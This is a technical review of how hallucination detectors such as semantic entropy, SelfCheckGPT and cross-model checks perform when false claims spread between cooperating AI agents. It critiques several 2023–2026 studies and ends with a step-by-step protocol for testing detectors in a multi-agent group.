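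Rechecking earlier steps did not reliably help. When the questions were accurate, reasoning that ended in a hallucination contained an average of 9.3 explicit rechecks, compared with 4.4 in reasoning that ended correctly. Harder questions may lead to both more rechecks and more hallucinations, so this doesn't prove that rechecking causes errors. Lu and colleagues also edited hallucinated reasoning to steer it towards the right answer. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination.

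Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.85 on this material, and SelfCheckGPT had 0.71. Detectors based on token entropy or attention were only slightly better than guessing, or worse than guessing. Comparing repeated answers can therefore expose many errors that a model's reasoning has reinforced, but it failed in some cases where the model kept returning to the same false claim, which made entropy lower than for correct reasoning. It also took up to two hours for a single input of 1,014 tokens.

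### How another agent's message lowers the score

When several AI agents work together, one agent's output often becomes part of another's prompt. Suppose agent B answers the coke question ten times on its own. It gives the correct 24.8 six times, 28.0 three times and 26.5 once, so the semantic entropy of its answers is 0.90.

Agent A then tells B in a message that the value is 28.0. B answers ten more times with the message in its prompt, and gives 28.0 nine times and 24.8 once. The entropy falls to 0.33, although B's most common answer has changed from the true value to a false one.

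The ten new answers all depend on A's message, so they are not independent evidence. If A had sent the correct figure and nine answers had followed it, the entropy would also be 0.33. The drop in entropy is a sign that the message influenced B, but it can't be used to tell whether the message was true.

For this invented example, the detectors would give:

| Detector | B alone, main answer 24.8 | B with A's message, main answer 28.0 |
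|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy, counted | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Soft count of meanings | 3 | 2 |
| EigenScore | Higher | Probably lower, with two groups of similar answers instead of three |
| LapEigvals | Depends on the probe | Could rise or fall |

LapEigvals's performance is hard to predict here because the attention maps it uses would include A's message. A probe might detect that B's answer draws heavily on the message, but B could draw just as heavily on a correct message. The probe would need training examples with both true and false messages to learn any difference between the two cases.

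The table is an inference from how the detectors work. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. It used GPT-4.1-mini to write passages pointing to plausible wrong answers for 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Three open models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 with a correct one and 15 with a misleading one.

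With a misleading passage, the share of correct answers to a question was usually close to zero. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that a model got mostly right on its own but mostly wrong with the passage. On these questions, the passage did not raise the model's uncertainty, which stayed low and, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B, fell.

This is good evidence that a false statement in the prompt can make a model repeatedly give wrong answers without making it less certain. It is weaker evidence about the detectors in the table, because Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the raw scores behind the token probabilities and did not measure semantic entropy or whether the wrong answers agreed with one another. Also, the passages were not messages from agents, and the prompt told the models to answer strictly from the sources supplied. An agent that is free to disagree with a message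 might do so more often than these models did.

### Resampling without the message

A developer can compare B's new answer with samples that B generates without A's message. In the example, only three of B's ten original answers support 28.0, so SelfCheckGPT with prompting would score that answer 0.70 instead of 0.10. If B answers before it reads any messages, the developer already has these samples.

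Some indirect evidence suggests that removing context helps. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. The models were building on their own earlier text, so the result may not apply to messages from other agents.

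Resampling misses A's error if B would make the same one on its own. It also causes false alarms when A's message is true but new to B. For example, if A reports the latest sales figures from a file that B can't open, B's own guesses will disagree with the message. Agents often exchange messages to share this kind of information, so false alarms could be common.

The message can also be hard to remove, because B may have copied the claim into its notes or a third agent may have repeated it. Samples that still include either version are not independent of A.

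### Asking a different model

Another option is to consult a second model, as in *SAC3* (2023), the early method that also rewords the question.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how much a second model can add. They first trained a neural network to approximate the best possible detector that uses only the NLI scores between ten answers from one model. The best existing detectors were already close to this limit, so a better formula for scoring the same ten answers is unlikely to help much.

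They then added ten answers from a second model and combined two averages:

score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the first model's answers + λ × disagreement between the two models' answers

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose B answers 28.0 all ten times. Another model, which has not seen A's message, answers 24.8 seven times and 28.0 three times. Disagreement within B's answers is 0, and disagreement between the models is 0.7. With λ = 0.5, the score is 0.35, compared with 0 from B's answers alone.

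Cross-checking with Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Even a weaker second model could help.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose consulting the second model only when the first model's disagreement is in a middle range. This kept 95% of the improvement while skipping 13.5% to 28% of the calls. But it accepts answers with very little disagreement without a cross-check, so it misses consistent errors, including those made consistent by a false message. A developer concerned about these errors would need to cross-check at least some of the answers that look most reliable.

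Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They also passed each question and answer through a second model and trained a probe on its hidden states. This needs no extra generations. Adding this probe to the first model's probe raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on a different dataset, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

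A larger second model helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, adding Llama-3.2-3B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. The probe on the 70B model scored 0.874 by itself, so most of the larger improvement came from using a more capable model.

Cross-checking fails when both models have learned the same error. If both learned 28.0 from the same popular web page, their answers agree and the score is 0. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models on ordinary factual questions, and the overlap could be much higher for widespread myths. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share nearly all their learned errors. Even a different model is not an independent check if A's message is in its context.

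When two models give different answers, you can't tell from the score which one is wrong. A weak second model may cause false alarms by getting the answer wrong. Like B, it may also lack the information A has just found.

### Checking an outside source

Checking a table of fuel properties can settle the coke question even if every model answers 28.0. It can also confirm a true message that is new to B, which neither resampling nor a second model can do reliably.

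Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages that a search program selected for each question. Many more answers became consistently correct, but some errors that had been consistent now varied with the wording of the question, because different wordings retrieved different passages. These errors are still a problem for users, but a detector that rewords the question has a chance of catching them.

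A bad source can make the problem worse, as the misleading passages did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. This risk is easy to overlook when agents share documents. If A writes 28.0 into a shared file and B checks its answer against that file, the check will confirm A's error. The check is independent only if the source's figure did not come from A, so the system must record where each claim came from.

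## Using detectors in a group of agents: what has been measured

If agent A tells agent B that the heating value of coke is 28.0, a detector may give the message a high score, but the score alone won't stop B from using the figure. The system also needs a rule for acting on scores. When a score is high, it could:

- block the message, so that B never receives it
- down-weight the message, so that it has less influence on B or on the group's final vote
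- verify the message against an outside source before passing it on
- isolate agent A, so that the group ignores everything A writes for the rest of the task.

False alarms do different harm under each rule. Blocking a true message deprives B of what A found, and isolating A discards A's correct claims too. Tests on single answers don't measure these effects, and a developer can't use them to predict how much a detector will reduce propagation, the passing of a false claim from one agent's output into another's.

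### Acting before the next agent uses the error

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested one checker at different points in a line of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst did calculations with them, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer looked for internal contradictions. After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The checker compared the agents' numbers with reference figures.

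| | No check | Check after the last agent | Check after every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all, but the two checks differed in more than timing. The handover checks gave the next agent a correction, while the final check only recorded errors, because no agent came after it. The final check could not have removed any false figures, so the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% probably reflects chance differences between runs. The experiment is stronger evidence for acting on a detection than for acting early.

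There is separate evidence that errors are harder to find when the check comes later. GPT-4o, judging without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. By the time the reviewer wrote its output, a false cost figure might have been turned into a growth rate and then into a sentence about "cost headwinds". The paper doesn't report the judge's false alarm rate.

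Repeating the same check added little. The first handover check caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the three checks had missed errors independently, only 10.6% of the false figures would have escaped them all, but 23.1% did. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correction, leaving a gap in the report.

SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and LapEigvals would probably catch fewer errors than this checker in the same positions, because they do not have the correct figures to compare with, as it did.

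### A linear model of how errors spread

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, puts these three kinds of detector into a group of agents and measures what happens. The paper models the spread of errors much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent has a hallucination rate, which is the share of its claims that are false. If H(t) is the list of the agents' rates in round t, the rates in the next round are:

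H(t+1) = P H(t) + ε(t)

In the weight matrix P, the entry in row i and column j measures how much agent j's errors add to agent i's errors in the next round. The diagonal entries measure how much each agent repeats its own errors, and ε(t) covers new errors and random variation.

Take two agents that both start with a hallucination rate of 0.10 and make no new errors. If each has a weight of 0.5 on its own errors and 0.4 on the other's, its next rate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.09. If the weight on its own errors is 0.7, the next rate is 0.11. Over five rounds the difference grows:

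| Own weight | Cross weight | Spectral radius | Rate in round 1 | Rate in round 5 | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 1.46 |

The spectral radius is the size of P's largest eigenvalue. Without new errors, hallucination dies out if the radius is below 1 and usually grows if it is above 1. The amplification factor is the agents' total hallucination rate in the last round divided by their total in the first.

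Jamshidi also calculates a reproduction number by averaging the row sums of P. It is meant to estimate how many further hallucinations one false claim produces. In this example it equals the spectral radius because every row has the same sum.

In general, the reproduction number and the spectral radius can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose P has the rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0), so one agent tends to keep its errors while the other only picks up errors from its partner. The reproduction number is 0.85, which suggests that errors will fade, but the spectral radius is 1.05, so they grow.

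An amplification factor above 1 does not prove self-sustaining spread, because new errors can also raise it. With a spectral radius of 0.9, a starting error rate of 0.05 and new errors adding 0.01 per round, each agent's error rate reaches 0.067 in round 5. The amplification factor is then 1.34, even though the errors passed on from earlier rounds are fading.

The weights in P depend on how likely an agent is to adopt a claim, which the paper models as:

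probability of adoption = σ(β₁ × sender's confidence − β₂ × disagreement + β₃ × sender's influence)

Here σ is the logistic function. Jamshidi doesn't report the values of the three β weights, so nobody else can recalculate the reproduction numbers. The probabilities are also always positive, so in the model one agent's errors can only add to another's. The model has no term for a correct message that fixes a mistake.

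### The experiment with six agents

The experiment used 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from TriviaQA, 1,317 in all. Six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered each question and exchanged answers over five rounds. Jamshidi compared SelfCheckGPT, an entropy-based detector and LapEigvals with a proposed defence that has three parts:

- Trust weights reduce the influence of agents with high hallucination rates. The weight is 1 / (1 + λH), so with λ = 5 an agent with a rate of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.5.
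- An external verifier judges whether each claim is valid.
- Isolation shuts out any agent whose hallucination rate exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 gave the best accuracy.

The comparison also included KnowHalu, which breaks questions into parts and checks claims against outside knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
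| One agent | 0.791 | 0.131 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Six agents, no defence | 0.812 | 0.118 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.826 | 0.101 | 1.24 | 0.97 |
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.097 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| LapEigvals | 0.836 | 0.093 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| KnowHalu | 0.841 | 0.089 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Proposed defence | 0.867 | 0.072 | 1.08 | 0.81 |

According to these figures, all the detectors reduced the spread of hallucinations. Hallucination grew by 34% over the five rounds without a defence, 24% with SelfCheckGPT, 21% with entropy, 19% with LapEigvals and 8% with the proposed defence. The undefended group was slightly more accurate than a single agent, despite the growth in errors.

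The undefended amplification factor depended on how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 in a ring, where each agent has few neighbours, 1.37 when every agent could read every other, and 1.45 in a network built around a few highly connected agents. It also rose with group size, from 1.18 with three agents to 1.61 with twelve.

### Does the experiment show that single-answer detectors are insufficient?

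Jamshidi concludes that conventional detectors are insufficient in groups because they do not explicitly capture how claims spread. The comparison can't establish this, because the defence also had an external verifier that SelfCheckGPT, entropy and LapEigvals lacked. Testing each part of the defence separately gave these results:

| Part of the defence | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor |
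|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 0.829 | 0.104 | 1.26 |
| Trust weights only | 0.836 | 0.097 | 1.23 |
| Verifier only | 0.844 | 0.089 | 1.18 |
| All three | 0.867 | 0.072 | 1.08 |

The two parts designed specifically for groups, isolation and trust weights, did no better than LapEigvals. The verifier on its own did about as well as KnowHalu. The defence's advantage comes from combining the parts. The paper never combines a detector with the same trust weights and isolation rule, which might have done as well as the full defence.

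The defence also depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy. When Jamshidi randomly altered 20% of its decisions, the hallucination rate rose to 0.101 and the amplification factor to 1.24, the same as with SelfCheckGPT. At 30%, the rate was 0.119 and the defence no longer helped. The unaltered verifier was much more accurate than this, agreeing with human annotators on about 93% of 1,000 claims, but a verifier for specialist or very recent claims might not be.

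The published algorithm calculates the amplification factor from hallucination rates based on the verifier's decisions. If the experiment worked this way, the defence was evaluated partly by its own verifier. The algorithm also uses the trust weights only in the final vote, after the last round, so they shouldn't be able to slow the spread between rounds. Yet a drop in the amplification factor from 1.34 to 1.23 is attributed to them.

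The paper does not say what happened when a detector flagged an answer. Blocking the answer, regenerating it and lowering its weight would have different effects. The paper also doesn't specify which kind of entropy it used, or how it ran LapEigvals, which needs attention maps, on GPT-5.3, a closed model that doesn't let users see them.

The agents answered at a temperature of 0.2. Samples drawn at low temperatures tend to agree even when the model is uncertain, which makes detectors that compare samples less effective. If SelfCheckGPT and the entropy detector drew their samples at this setting, the experiment underestimates how well they can detect hallucinations.

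A reduction in spread doesn't prove that a detector found any errors, because blocking messages at random can also reduce spread. In the two-agent example with a radius of 1.1, blocking half of all messages at random would cut the average cross weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and the radius to 0.9. The experiment had no random-blocking condition, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. The amplification factors for three kinds of attack don't match the hallucination rates it reports for each round:

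| Attack on an undefended group | Rate in round 1 | Rate in round 5 | Round 5 divided by round 1 | Stated amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents make matching false claims | 0.071 | 0.112 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| One agent inserts false claims | 0.082 | 0.146 | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| The verifier is biased towards accepting false claims | 0.089 | 0.164 | 1.84 | 1.45 |

The last attack is puzzling because an undefended group should have no verifier to bias. For groups that were not under attack, one table gives a hallucination rate of 0.018 and a reproduction number of 0.34, while another gives 0.006 and 0.04. The paper also reports 31,608 agent outputs, which is four per agent for each question. But a single run of five rounds would produce 39,510, and Jamshidi reports 100 runs per configuration.

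The amplification factors for SelfCheckGPT, entropy and LapEigvals differ by only 0.05, much less than these discrepancies. The study is reasonable evidence that acting on some kind of check reduces spread, but a developer can't use it to choose between detectors.

It also does not show how often errors grow without an attacker. The undefended results in the main comparison also appear in the test of the defence's parts, where the paper calls the conditions adversarial. Without an attack, errors did not grow: the amplification factor was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another.

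### Asking again when semantic entropy is high

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a system in which a lead agent gives subtasks to worker agents. For each worker's response, the system samples four more at temperature 0.85 and uses them to calculate semantic entropy and semantic density (how closely the answers cluster in a numerical representation of their meaning). The lead agent accepts the response if entropy is at most 1.1 and density is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it usually rewords the request, tries another worker or consults several at once.

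The effect on accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Benchmark | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | 70% | 78% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (questions that link several documents) | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA (questions that link several documents) | 68% | 54% |

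Knowlton and colleagues suggest that the scores help when workers give vague or conflicting answers, but not when they lack a fact or retrieve the wrong evidence. On TruthfulQA, workers often hedged, and asking again could get them to commit to an answer. On StrategyQA, many of the remaining errors came from a false premise that a worker stated consistently. These errors triggered neither alarm, as expected of detectors that measure disagreement.

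The 14-point drop on HotpotQA is a reason not to assume that a second attempt is harmless. If the first response is correct but its wording or level of detail varies between samples, the rule can make the lead agent seek another response, which may be worse.

The entropy threshold is also quite permissive. If the five responses count equally and the logarithm is natural, responses that split 2, 2 and 1 among three meanings have an entropy of about 1.05 and pass. The entropy test alone would flag the responses only if they had at least four different meanings.

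### Chains in which the hallucination score falls

Hallucination can decrease as answers pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor of about 0.64.

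Factual accuracy fell as well, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two measures can move together because the hallucination score is not simply the share of false claims. It blends a claim's similarity to reference facts, its resemblance to typical hallucinations and a language model's judgement, so even a correct claim can score well above zero. An agent can also lower its score by leaving things out. Tracking claims from one agent to the next gave this breakdown:

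| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still hallucinated | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected, so that a true claim was lost or distorted | 3.8% |
| Changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Corrections were far more common than amplification, but deleted and overcorrected claims made up 15.2% of the total. This helps explain how answers could become safer by one measure and less accurate by another. A single agent had an accuracy of 0.792 in the same study, so the longer chain did not improve accuracy.

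Part of the fall in the score comes from the order of the models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama-3-70B always went third. Jamshidi and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination score of the three models and Llama the lowest, so the score would fall along the chain even if the agents didn't use each other's output.

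A smaller test that varied the order of the agents helps separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.422 when it went first in the main experiment. Reading other agents' answers therefore seems to have lowered its score, although by less than the headline figure suggests. When Llama went last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271.

### Debate and uncertainty weights

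Debate is a more deliberate way to correct errors. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) cites earlier work in which debate improved factual accuracy and did better than a majority vote. Debate can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer when one agent states it confidently. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the benefit of debate depends on the number of rounds, the speaking order and whether agents see each other's reasoning or only their conclusions.

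Yoffe and colleagues tried to reduce false agreement by telling each agent how uncertain the others were. Three copies of the same model debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. After each round, the researchers measured the uncertainty of every answer, mainly with average token entropy. They passed it on by either writing a confidence rating from 1 to 10 into the next prompt or changing the model's attention to each answer.

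The attention method divides the attention on each answer by that answer's uncertainty, then rescales the results so that the total stays the same. For example, if two answers each have an attention weight of 0.3 and their uncertainties are 0.5 and 1.0, dividing gives 0.6 and 0.3. Rescaling then gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the more certain answer gets twice as much attention as the other.

To find out how much a better detector would help, they also tested a perfect one that knew which answers were correct. These are the average accuracies:

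| Debate | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Token entropy, written in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Token entropy, used to change attention to all answers | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Perfect detector, written in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Perfect detector, used to change attention to all answers | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Token entropy helped very little. Its AUROC in these debates was only 0.627, so it often gave a wrong answer more weight than a right one. With Mistral-7B, the perfect detector raised accuracy by 14 points when it controlled attention, but by only 4 when its verdicts appeared in the prompt. A detector's usefulness therefore depends on how much it influences the agents, as well as on its accuracy.

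Weighting is also limited because it depends only on relative uncertainty, so if all three agents give the same wrong answer with equal certainty, every answer keeps its original weight. This is likely to happen often when the agents are copies of one model. Changing attention also requires an open model. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) more simply adds each answer's average negative log-likelihood to the prompts, which requires only token probabilities.

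### Estimating risk before the agents speak

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, estimate which agents will go wrong before any of them has written a word. Their method, HalluProp, reads the question, each agent's role description and the plan of who can message whom. From labelled examples, it learns to estimate each agent's own risk π and the probability t that a hallucination will pass along each link. It then combines them:

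hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × Π(1 − tⱼᵢ hⱼ)

The product runs over all the agents that send messages to agent i. If B has a risk of 0.1 on its own, A has a risk of 0.5, and a hallucination passes from A to B with probability 0.4, then B's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.28. HalluProp repeats the calculation a few times so that risk can spread through several agents. As in Jamshidi's linear model, messages can only add risk, so the calculation doesn't account for agents that correct others.

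The method had an average AUROC of 0.846 across four models and three sets of questions. Lin and colleagues then used its scores either to cut off the riskiest agent's outgoing messages or to give that agent a more cautious role description. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 55.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 56.7% |
| GUARDIAN, which looks for error patterns in the agents' messages | 63.5% |
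| HalluProp, cutting off the riskiest agent's messages | 63.6% |
| HalluProp, rewriting the riskiest agent's role | 67.6% |

SelfCheckGPT improved on plain debate by only one point. Its diagnosis took 308 seconds per question, while HalluProp's took less than a second, not counting the time the agents then take to answer the question.

The test suited HalluProp because some agents' role descriptions, which were part of the method's input, contained irrelevant or misleading content. Part of its success may therefore come from detecting bad instructions, and rewriting those would be expected to help. Giving every agent the cautious description would be a useful comparison. HalluProp also doesn't identify which claim will be false, so it is better suited to checking a group's design than its messages.

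### Testing detectors in a real group

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** Take them from the group's real work, and record what each agent answers before it reads any messages. Include some questions on which the agents are consistently wrong.

2. **Insert errors and log them.** Change a name or figure in one agent's message, as Singh and Pawar did, and keep the original. Include small changes, since theirs were at least 15% for dollar amounts. Add some true messages that contain information new to the other agents, because these are where false alarms do the most harm.

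3. **Run the group without a detector.** Measure how often agents repeat each false claim after receiving it, and subtract how often they made the same claim on their own. If B gives 28.0 in 30% of its answers alone and 90% after reading A's message, the message added 60 points.

4. **Run the detector without acting on its scores.** Measure how many false messages it catches at each handover, and at what false alarm rate. Set the threshold on separate questions. Sample at a temperature that produces varied answers, even if the agents themselves run at a lower one.

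5. **Turn on one rule at a time.** Test blocking, down-weighting, verification and isolation separately, using the same detector. If one method gets an external verifier, give it to the others as well.

6. **Add random flags and perfect flags.** The random version should flag as many messages as the detector does, which reveals how much of the benefit comes simply from passing on fewer messages. The perfect version uses the log of inserted errors. If perfect flags barely help, a better detector won't help much either, and the rule needs to change.

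7. **Measure the final answers as well as the spread.** Report accuracy, the share of true messages that got through, and the extra time and computation. Give the hallucination rate for each round alongside the amplification factor. A rise from 0.005 to 0.010 doubles the rate but adds far fewer errors than a rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

8. **Use enough questions to see a difference.** With 200 inserted errors and a 40% adoption rate, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It is wider if several errors share a question, so calculate it by resampling whole questions rather than single claims.
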